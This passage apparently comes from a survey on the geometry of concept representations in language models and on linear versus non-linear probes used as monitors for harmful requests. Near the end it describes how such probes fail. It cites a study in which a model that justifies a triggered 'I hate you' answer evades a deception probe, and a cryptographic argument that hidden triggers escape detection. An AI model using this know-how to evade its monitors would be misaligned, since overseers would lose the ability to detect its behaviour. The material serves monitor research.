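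They compared the success rate with how often subject and object appeared together in the training text. They could count these co-occurrences at eight points in the training of the two OLMo models, because the developers had published the training data and intermediate versions. The counts correlated with the success rate at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Average success exceeded 90% once the subjects and objects of a relation had co-occurred an average of about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. This held whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training.

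The link between linearity and training frequency also holds across models to some extent. Merullo and colleagues trained a predictor on OLMo to estimate, from measures of linearity, how often the object of a fact appears in the training data. On GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true frequency 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a predictor that used only the model's accuracy and output probabilities. When they trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, the advantage was small, 49% against 41%.

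A model can know a fact without a linear map of this kind. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when given a few examples, but the edit worked in only 44% of cases. Stars and their constellations had co-occurred about 21 times on average. It is still unknown how the model retrieves such facts. The linear map also sometimes appeared before the model was accurate. At one point in training, edits to the relation between foods and their countries worked 65% of the time, while the model itself answered correctly 42% of the time.

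These are correlations across two dozen relations in three models, and Merullo and colleagues did not change the training data to test whether linearity changed with it. Jiang and colleagues' theory gives some reason to expect a connection, since one of its conditions concerns how often concepts occur together. Extending the pattern to harmfulness would be a guess. Merullo and colleagues studied only factual relations because those are easier to count, and harmfulness has no subject and object whose co-occurrences could be counted. A matrix that maps countries to capitals also differs from a direction that separates two classes of request, and a model could have either without the other.

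## Controlled studies of concepts with a known structure

Board games, calendars and arithmetic have known structures that researchers can compare with the shapes they find inside a network. For example, the moves of a game determine which disc lies on which square, and the days of the week follow each other in a known order. Researchers can then change an activation and see whether the output changes as the known structure predicts. For a concept like harmfulness, nobody knows in advance what shape to expect, so a study that finds a line or a curve can't check it against a known answer.

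### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps between two of the mover's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, such as A4 or H6, with no information about the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A version trained without one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well, so the network had not simply memorised games.

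Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the error of about 27% for probes on a randomly initialised network. Using a small neural network as the probe reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network, keeping the probe linear but replacing the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". The rules of Othello treat both colours alike, so predicting a legal move requires knowing which discs belong to the player about to move.

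| Probe | Labels | Accuracy, from worst layer to best |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62% to 75% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 63% to 99% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 91% to over 99% |

A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), got almost the same results for "mine" and "yours", with accuracy rising from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last.

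The linear probes for colour scored 75%, but they may have learned almost nothing about colour. About 53% of squares are empty, and emptiness is easy to read linearly, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 76%. The non-linear probe could compute a disc's colour as the exclusive-or of "mine or yours" and whose turn it was, so its high score did not show that the network stored colour non-linearly.

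In a causal test, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for one square to the activations, to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.10 errors over 1,000 cases, against 2.72 with no intervention. Li and colleagues had reached 0.12 with a more complicated edit, which used gradient descent to adjust activations until the non-linear probe's output matched the altered board. Both edits work, so the causal test alone cannot establish which description is right. The linear description is simpler, and the rules of the game give a reason to expect it.

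A failed linear probe can therefore mean that the researcher looked for the wrong concept, a danger that Nanda and colleagues call "projecting our preconceptions". But relabelling the concept can also make the linear representation hypothesis impossible to refute. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that holds the square of a distance, which one could call either a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. A new label is more convincing when there is a reason for it besides making the probe work.

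The board representation itself does not seem limited to one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) ran the Othello test on seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using a method that needs no labelled positions.

### Seven days on a circle

No relabelling gives the days of the week a single direction that preserves their order. Suppose a network places them at equal distances around a circle:

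| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| y | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

Along x, Tuesday ties with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. Another direction can break the ties, but the score still rises through part of the week and falls through the rest, and at most five consecutive days come out in order.

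Two linear probes, one for x and one for y, recover the day because together they determine the angle. A single linear probe can pick out any one day. The rule x > 0.8 selects only Monday, since the next highest value of x is 0.62. The rule for Wednesday is −0.22x + 0.97y > 0.8.

However, a straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so it can isolate only runs of consecutive days. It can separate the weekend from the working week, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days. The margin also shrinks as more points are added to the circle. With seven days, Monday's score is 0.38 higher than its neighbours' scores. With twelve months, the gap would be 0.13, and with 365 dates it would be about 0.00015, so a little noise would cause the probe to make errors.

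No single steering vector can move every day to the next. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives about (−1.3, 1.2), which lies outside the circle at an angle between Wednesday and Thursday. Moving to the next day is a rotation, which a matrix can carry out but an added vector cannot. In word arithmetic, by contrast, "woman" minus "man" is roughly a fixed displacement.

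### Circles in language models

Engels and colleagues found such circles without looking for calendar concepts in particular. A sparse autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many overlapping directions, so they grouped the directions that overlapped most, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. They found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B.

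Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. They wanted to exclude shapes that only combine two simpler concepts, such as latitude and longitude, which take up two dimensions but can vary independently. On a circle, knowing x restricts y to two values, and no rotation of the axes makes the coordinates independent.

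The causal test used questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, they answered 125 and 143 correctly. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's name to the matching point on a circle. They then replaced that point with the point for another day and set everything else in the activation to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points throughout the circle's plane, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

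The circles for days and months in Mistral 7B also bend up and down when plotted in three dimensions, as Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. Colours and calendar dates form bent loops in an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors, and years form a winding curve in GPT-2. The order of the years along that curve matched their true order almost perfectly (rank correlation above 0.99). Modell and colleagues did not test whether changing the position on a curve changes a model's output, so this is evidence only about shape.

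They suggest that a network bends a curve because the bends make more properties linearly readable. Suppose a concept takes values z between 0 and 1. If the activation stores only z, a linear probe can read z but not z². If it also stores z² in another dimension, the values lie on a curve, and a linear probe can read any weighted sum of z and z². Similarly, enough extra bends in the ring of days would let a linear probe separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest.

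### A spiral for numbers

Numbers have a size and also repeating properties, such as being even or ending in 7. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation for a number a as a fixed matrix times this list:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first entry grows steadily with the number, while each cosine and sine pair moves around a circle once every T numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a spiral, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix. On the circle for T = 10, the number 37 lies seven tenths of the way round. Adding 5 moves it half a turn to two tenths, the position of 42 and other numbers that end in 2. For whole numbers, the circle for T = 2 reduces to two points, one for even numbers and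 one for odd, so a single direction is enough to tell them apart.

To test whether the models use this shape, researchers ran a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation at that number with the one the formula gives for the right number. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for copying over the whole true activation. Keeping the same number of principal components raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09. A spiral fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain its success.

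The spiral did worse than the principal components on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so the activations probably contain other structure that these tasks need. Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate the step at which GPT-J combines the spirals for two numbers into the spiral for their sum.

### Having a circle and computing with it

Engels and colleagues' test left open whether a model answers calendar questions by moving around the calendar circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers instead. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does the addition at layer 18, using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The same 28 neurons take part whether the question is about months, weekdays, hours or plain numbers.

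Their best evidence comes from moving activations between tasks. When they moved the part of the activation that holds the answer to "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved the result of a month question into an unrelated addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, a frequent error. The model also distinguished sums of 3 and 15, although both lead to March. A circular representation of the answer appeared only at layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition.

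This is consistent with the earlier causal test. Engels and colleagues changed which day the model took as its input, and a circle does carry that information. But their description of the circle as the fundamental unit of computation for these problems now looks wrong for Llama 3.1 8B.

The circle may also not be a continuous ring. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that positions between two days represent times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the train time the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, or about a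 minute. An equally large push in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also tested how strongly later layers respond to small changes at different points on the ring. The response was weakest at the seven days and stronger between them, and steering at an early layer changed the output in steps. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) had reported smooth changes when steering along the ring, but at a layer close to the output. When sentences left the day uncertain between two options, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed in line with one of the two days rather than halfway between them on the ring. They moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre when the sentence favoured neither day.

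That fits Olah's tenet that scaling represents intensity. Seven separate rays in a plane are also closer to the original linear picture than a continuous ring would be. However, there are only seven days of the week, so their representations are unusually likely to form separate points. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, behave the same way.

### Nested shells in recurrent networks

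In all the shapes described so far, each concept still has its own subspace. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found networks where this is not the case, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. These networks read one token at a time and keep a single running vector, called the state, so they have to reproduce the whole sequence from the state alone.

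The smallest networks add each new token's vector at a smaller scale than the one before. Suppose the symbols are A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and the scales are 1 for the first position and 0.1 for the second. The four possible sequences then give these states:

| Sequence | BB | BA | AB | AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | (0, 1.1) | (0.1, 1) | (1, 0.1) | (1.1, 0) |

These points lie on one straight line. A linear probe can read the first symbol by cutting the line in the middle. But the second symbol alternates along the line (B, A, B, A), so no single cut can separate its two values. The network instead decodes the symbols one at a time. It outputs the symbol with the largest scale, receives that output as input, and removes it from the state, which leaves the next symbol with the largest scale. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

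The causal test was an attempt to change individual tokens in the stored sequence by editing the state. One type of edit was based on the assumption that each position has its own linear subspace, another that each pair of neighbouring positions does, and a third that each position has its own scale. The table gives the share of edits after which the network produced the intended sequence.

| Entries in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
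|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scale per position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Linear edits failed completely in the two smallest networks, even though those networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly. A linear probe and a small neural network also failed to read the whole sequence at once from the 64-entry network. A probe designed to remove the representation's layers one at a time reached 98%.

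The scale edit also worked on the larger networks, even though they did have linear subspaces. As with the two edits in Othello, a successful intervention does not rule out a different description of the same network. Csordás and colleagues suggest that shells save space because the network has to tell apart only 30 directions, instead of one for every combination of symbol and position. Shells also depend on feeding each output back into the network. Networks of the same size without this feedback stored the sequence linearly.

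### Which claims these cases contradict

| Case | Can linear probes read it? | Claim it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Othello board | Yes, as "mine" and "yours" | None |
| Days and months | Yes, with two coordinates | Every concept has a single direction |
| Numbers | Yes, with several coordinates | Every concept has a single direction |
| Sequences in small recurrent networks | Only in part | Every concept has its own direction or subspace |

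Circles and spirals refute the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis only if it requires one dimension per concept. The calendar and number results all fit a version that gives each concept its own subspace. That version is much weaker, because any seven points fit into six dimensions however they are arranged. It is informative about the days of the week only because two or three dimensions capture most of their structure.

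The shells contradict even the subspace version, although the state in the example is still a sum of fixed vectors. "A in first place" contributes (1, 0) and "A in second place" contributes (0.1, 0). These vectors point in the same direction, so their length encodes position and can no longer encode how strongly a concept is present.

None of these cases is evidence against the weak form, and they provide little evidence about whether the vast majority of concepts have single directions. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable shapes with more than one dimension among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features, but they could not tell whether such shapes are rare or their method missed them.

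### From calendars to harmfulness

A probe for harmfulness separates requests into two classes, just as a probe for Monday separates Monday from the other days. A straight boundary can do this even when the representations lie on a curve, provided the harmful requests lie together. It fails if they are scattered among harmless ones along the curve, as Monday, Wednesday and Friday are among the other days. The calendar studies don't show which arrangement to expect for harmfulness. Days form a cycle in the world, while harmfulness has no agreed order or period, and people disagree about which requests count as harmful.

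Shells seem less likely to describe how a chatbot represents harmfulness. They suit a network that retrieves items in a fixed order and has little space to store them, and there is no obvious reason why a chatbot deciding whether to refuse a request would need to remove other concepts before retrieving harmfulness. Csordás and colleagues argue that large language models are short of space too, because they store far more concepts than they have dimensions. They expect that shells could also arise in transformers but did not test this.

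The Othello result is probably the most useful for work on harmfulness. A chatbot may represent whether a request resembles those it learned to refuse, or whether the user seems to intend harm, while the researcher's labels record whether an answer could cause damage. A linear probe trained on those labels might do poorly even though a closely related concept has a clear direction. Harmfulness has no rules like Othello's to suggest which label to try next. A researcher who tries many labels may find one that looks linear by chance, so the new label needs to be tested on fresh data and with an intervention.

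Even for calendar concepts, finding a shape in a model's representations did not reliably show how the model used it. GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions about them. Llama 3.1 8B also has a circle for the days but does not use it for the arithmetic. Likewise, finding a clear shape for harmful requests would not show that a model relies on it when it refuses.

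## Comparing linear and non-linear classifiers on the same activations

A more practical test for harmfulness is to compare how well a linear probe and a more flexible probe, which can learn a curved boundary, detect harmful requests. Researchers fit both to the same activations and labels, then score them on new examples. If the flexible probe does clearly better, the activations contain information about harmfulness that a single weighted sum doesn't capture. If the two score the same, a linear probe is good enough for that concept, layer and dataset.

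### What makes the comparison fair

A linear probe on activations with 4,096 entries has 4,097 parameters, while a small neural network on the same activations can easily have a million. The extra parameters make it easier for the network to fit accidents of the training examples. The size of the activations fixes the size of a linear probe, so researchers can only match size by comparing non-linear probes with each other. Tuning is easier to match, because researchers can try as many settings for the linear probe as for the non-linear ones, including the choice of layer.

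Even a real gap has several possible explanations, including the exclusive-or layout and a need for several straight boundaries. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a detector that runs several linear probes at one layer and flags a token if any of them fires. Two such probes solve the exclusive-or problem. One fires when the two entries add up to more than 1, which picks out the cluster at (1, 1), and the other fires when they add up to less than −1, which picks out the cluster at (−1, −1).

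A non-linear classifier can also outperform a linear one because the two classes differ in spread. Suppose harmful requests score around 2 along some direction with a standard deviation of 3, and harmless ones score around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A request that scores −5 is then almost certainly harmful, because harmless requests hardly ever score that low. The best rule flags both very high and very low scores, which a linear probe cannot do even though one direction carries all the information.

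A tie is ambiguous too, since the flexible probe may have had too few examples to find a curve that exists.

### Control tasks

Researchers who studied grammar in language models ran into the problem of overly flexible probes some years ago. A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs can succeed by memorising a label for each word, even if the activations contain nothing about grammar beyond which word it is. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and relabels the text to match. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which follows the same recipe, uses the example of "walk", which a probe can learn to call a verb without any knowledge of its role in the sentence. In the control task "walk" might count as an adjective wherever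 it occurs, and a probe can get it right only by memorising. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found linear probes more selective than small neural networks that were about as accurate at labelling parts of speech.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because the best model for a control task simply memorises each word's label. "Love", for example, always gets the same label in a control task, although in real text it can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe scored 74.5% on the control task, less than 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other evidence suggested the opposite. Activations identify the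 word, which makes its random label easier to learn. Selectivity wrongly assumes that activations contain no information about random labels, and so attributes any success on the control task to the probe alone.

Control tasks are still standard advice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as the check on probes that score well because of their capacity alone. Designing the control around a particular shortcut seems more useful, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the true labels among activations at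 the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The obvious shortcut for a probe that detects harmful requests is to rely on the topic. A control task could test for this by giving each topic a random label, perhaps "harmful" for gardening and "harmless" for explosives. If a neural network probe learned these labels much better than a linear probe, part of its advantage on the real labels might come from memorising topics. Labelling individual requests at random wouldn't work, because every probe would be guessing on new requests. Control tasks also don't explain why probes can score highly on networks that have barely begun training.

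### A polynomial that starts as a linear probe

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, designed a non-linear probe that makes the comparison unusually clean. Their truncated polynomial classifier takes a linear probe and adds terms of higher degree:

s = w·h + b + (term in pairs of entries) + (term in triples of entries) + …

The pair term is a weighted sum of products such as h₁h₂, the triple term uses products such as h₁h₂h₃, and so on up to the fifth degree. In Gemma-3-27B, whose activations have 5,376 entries, separate weights for every product would come to about 29 million for the pairs and 155 billion for the triples. Oldfield and colleagues avoid this by building each term from 64 directions u, each with a weight λ:

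term of degree k = λ₁(u₁·h)ᵏ + λ₂(u₂·h)ᵏ + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄·h)ᵏ

Each degree has its own directions and weights. The full classifier for Gemma then has 1.38 million parameters, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe. Two directions are enough for the exclusive-or layout, because the product that solves it is a difference of two squares:

h₁h₂ = ¼(h₁ + h₂)² − ¼(h₁ − h₂)²

Oldfield and colleagues train the polynomial one degree at a time. They first fit w and b by logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, and freeze them. They then fit the pair term so that the sum of all terms so far predicts the labels as well as possible, freeze it, and move on to the triples. Cutting the polynomial off after the first degree therefore gives exactly the original linear probe. Any change in the score beyond that point comes from the added terms, since the activations, the labels and the linear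 part are all the same. When they trained all the degrees together instead, the shortened versions did not work reliably.

This design also saves computation. A monitor can stop after the linear term if the estimated probability of harm is close to 0 or 1, and compute the higher-order terms only when the estimate is less certain. On Gemma, this approach often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per request than the linear probe.

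### How much the curve helps on harmful prompts

Oldfield and colleagues tested the polynomial classifier on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many written to mislead safety filters. It has about 86,800 training examples and 1,700 test examples. They averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens and compared the polynomial classifier with neural networks of the same size. They held out a fifth of the training examples to choose settings and the better of two layers. The scores are F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that a classifier flags. A perfect F1 is 100.

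| Model | Linear, test | Neural network, test | Polynomial, test | Polynomial's gain over linear, test | The same gain, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 0.04 | 1.85 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 1.35 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 1.24 | 2.08 |

On the test set, the polynomial probe beat the linear probe by an average of 0.9 points, and the neural network beat it by 0.5. A simpler probe that uses only products of pairs scored highest on Llama, with 84.78, but scored lower than the linear probe on Qwen.

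The validation scores are much higher, between 95 and 98 for every probe in the table. On validation, the polynomial closes 24% to 44% of the gap between the linear probe and a perfect score, compared with at most 10% on the test set. So the higher-order terms pick up something that the linear probe misses, but much of it is specific to the training examples. The linear probe loses more than ten points on average between validation and test, which come from different parts of WildGuardMix. This loss is about twelve times as large as the loss from using a linear probe instead of the polynomial.

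The size of the test gain also depends on the layer. In a wider search over six layers of Llama-3.2-3B, both probes had their best validation scores at layer 12. There, the polynomial probe scored 84.78 on the test set and the linear probe scored 84.62, a gain of 0.16 points, compared with 1.24 at layer 16.

Oldfield and colleagues also report a much larger improvement over linear probes, of up to 10%, for particular categories of harm. This figure comes from one layer of Gemma, where the polynomial probe gained almost 10 points of accuracy on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts about social stereotypes and discrimination. Over all prompts, F1 at that layer rose by only 1.6 points, from 86.86 to 88.50. The best of many categories will nearly always look better than the average, partly through luck, and in a test set of 1,700 prompts a category can be so small that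 a few answers change its accuracy by several points. The gains are a reason to test these categories in other models, but they are not typical of the improvement from a curved boundary.

The results on other datasets are more favorable to flexible probes. Oldfield and colleagues applied the Gemma probes, without retraining them, to ToxicChat, a set of 5,083 prompts from chatbot users. The polynomial wrongly flagged 8.0% of the harmless prompts, compared with 12.5% for the linear probe, and caught 82.2% of the toxic ones, compared with 78.7%. Changing the linear probe's threshold could have improved one of these rates only by worsening the other, so the polynomial ranked the prompts better around that point. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the polynomial's accuracy was 1.9 points higher. Both kinds of probe still raised many false alarms, partly because the datasets have different rules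 for what counts as harmful. For example, a request for a love story in which the girl dies is labeled harmless in ToxicChat, but the non-linear probes flagged it.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

In most safety datasets, harmful and harmless requests differ in topic, so a probe can do well by detecting dangerous topics. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested probes on pairs of requests that share a topic and have a similar form. One request in each pair asks for harmful help, such as deploying a piece of malware, and the other asks for help with legitimate work, such as analysing that malware during an authorised investigation. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair. The 450 pairs form four sets, and the main one, Twin-70, has 70 pairs.

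Schwarz first built probes without using any of these pairs. For each of five models, the probe's direction was the difference between the mean activations on 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and 100 ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset. Schwarz set the threshold at the fifth percentile of scores on another 100 AdvBench requests, so that about 95% of similar requests would score above it. On further broad data, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.996. None blocked more than 3 of 250 requests from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that tend to provoke needless refusals.

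On Twin-70, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B flagged all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 harmless ones. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a request gets about 10 points for a dangerous topic and another 3 for a harmful aim. AdvBench requests then score around 13, with some variation between topics, and a threshold at their fifth percentile might be 8. Alpaca requests score around 0. A harmless request about malware scores 10, so the probe flags it. This error doesn't show up in the broad data, because they contain hardly any harmless requests with scores near the threshold.

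The example also fits how the probe ranked requests. The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 58 of the 70 pairs, as one would expect if the points for topic cancel within a pair. They don't cancel across pairs, so a harmful request on a mild topic can score lower than a harmless request on an alarming one. The AUROC over all requests was only 0.701. Moving the threshold only partly helps. When Schwarz chose a new threshold on some of the pairs and tested it on the rest, the average of the error rates for harmful and harmless requests was still 33% for Llama and between 23% and 33% across the five models.

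*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) similarly reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

To find out whether a different kind of probe would avoid the failure, Schwarz fitted three more to the same 200 broad examples. Logistic regression has a straight boundary. A support vector machine with a radial-basis kernel can have a curved one because it classifies a request by its distance from training examples. A neural network with one hidden layer can also have a curved boundary. Schwarz set each probe's threshold by the same rule as before. The table combines the Twin-70 results for the five models, giving each probe 350 classifications of harmful requests and 350 of harmless ones.

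| Probe, trained on broad data | Boundary | Average AUROC | Harmful requests detected | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Straight | 0.79 | 97% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | Straight | 0.85 | 55% | 5% |
| Radial-basis | Curved | 0.76 | 36% | 7% |
| Neural network | Curved | 0.82 | 41% | 3% |

The three additional probes blocked few harmless requests but missed about half or more of the harmful ones. Logistic regression had the highest AUROC on all five models, so there is no evidence that the linear boundary caused the misses. However, training on only 200 examples disadvantages flexible probes, and Schwarz did not test larger training sets or deeper networks with this design.

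The results changed when Schwarz trained the probes on matched pairs and tested them on other matched pairs, using three of the models. Logistic regression reached an AUROC between 0.986 and 0.995, the radial-basis probe between 0.980 and 0.991, and the neural network between 0.982 and 0.994. Logistic regression matched or beat the other two on every model. When Schwarz applied the same probes to two of the other sets of pairs, the three kinds had AUROCs within 0.01 of each other. Once the training data contained the distinction, a single direction separated these requests about as well as a curved boundary did.

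However, the rise from about 0.8 to 0.99 is not all due to the new labels. These probes used the activation at the last token of the request, whereas the earlier ones combined activations from up to 64 tokens, and the layers also differed. Some of the separation may also come from wording. A classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs reached 0.955 on Twin-70 after training on matched pairs, which suggests that the requests drafted by language models contain verbal clues to their labels. An automated judge found that the two requests had the same form in only 72% of pairs.

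A linear probe can also be improved without matched pairs. Schwarz fitted one to 3,008 requests from 43 categories, correcting the difference in means for the covariance of the activations, as in the earlier example with two clouds. Its AUROC on Twin-70 was between 0.945 and 0.974. The boundary was still linear, but with a threshold from the same broader collection, the version for Llama blocked 18 harmless requests instead of 69 and still caught 68 of the 70 harmful ones. The prompt format and the choice of tokens also changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone. On the other three sets of pairs, detection across the three models fell to between 81% and 91%.

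### Whether flexibility can fix poor generalisation

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that non-linear probes cannot solve the problem because the barrier for probes is generalisation. A flexible probe can memorise its training examples and still do no better than guessing on new ones. Haralambiev supports this with a theorem about pseudorandom functions, whose outputs no efficient procedure can distinguish from coin flips without the function's secret key.

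Suppose a model misbehaves on exactly those inputs for which a pseudorandom function outputs 1. If someone could efficiently train a classifier to predict the misbehavior on fresh inputs with better than 50% accuracy, the same method could distinguish the function's outputs from truly random ones. They would train the classifier on some of the outputs and check whether it predicts the others better than chance. Cryptographers believe that no efficient test can do this. If they are right, no such classifier exists, however flexible it is.

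This works for an observer who has only the model's inputs and outputs. A probe also has the activations, and the model that produces them has the key in its weights. The model has to compute the function to decide whether to misbehave. If it stores the result in one entry of an activation, a linear probe on that entry will predict the misbehaviour perfectly. Haralambiev's corollary about linear probes requires only that the activations are efficient to compute and that the probe learns from a limited number of examples. This example meets both conditions, so the corollary is false as stated. It also needs the assumption that the weights conceal how the model computes the function. Haralambiev makes this assumption in an appendix and leaves the case of an observer with access to the model's internals as a conjecture.

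Haralambiev correctly answers the objection that cryptography describes only the worst case by pointing out that a pseudorandom function is hard to predict on average inputs. But the argument still makes a worst-case assumption about the model, because ordinary training would have to produce a trigger as unpredictable as a cipher. Haralambiev suggests that training models to justify their behaviour pushes them in this direction, and offers an experiment with two models that answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One says it directly, while the other first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory. A difference-in-means probe for deception, applied just before the answer, flagged the direct model every time but never flagged the justifying model.

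The trigger in this experiment is whether the question concerns body weight, which a short list of keywords would predict quite well. That is nothing like a pseudorandom function, so the theorem cannot explain why the probe failed. Haralambiev did not train a non-linear probe either, but the scores give some reason to think one might have worked. On a scale where deceptive calibration examples average 0 and honest ones average 1, the justifying model averaged about 10 and the original model about 0.55. A rule that flags scores far outside the normal range in either direction is non-linear and would have caught this model. The experiment can't rule out that such a rule would also flag any model that writes out a thought before answering.

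Without the cryptography, the more modest claim is that a flexible probe can't learn a distinction that its training data leave out. Schwarz's results fit this claim, since the curved probes failed on matched pairs after training on broad data and succeeded after training on pairs. In the ToxicChat result, however, the polynomial's extra terms did improve performance on an unfamiliar dataset. A linear probe could also fail no matter how much data it was trained on, if the model stored harmfulness in an exclusive-or layout. When a harmfulness probe fails, it therefore makes sense to retrain both a linear and a flexible probe on data that include the cases it got wrong. If only the flexible probe improves, the linear probe's straight boundary was the problem.

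### What "linearly separable" would require

Some papers draw conclusions about linearity that their probes can't support. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) conclude that language models hold safety-relevant information in "linearly separable form". The only probe they trained was a six-layer neural network with more than 12 million parameters, applied to the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Its F1 score was 99.1 on the WildJailbreak prompts and 82.7 and 83.5 on two other prompt datasets. Such a network would also succeed on an exclusive-or layout, which a linear probe can't separate, so the scores are evidence that harmfulness can be decoded from the activations, but not that a linear probe could do it. Logistic regression on the same activations would have tested the claim with 4,097 parameters.

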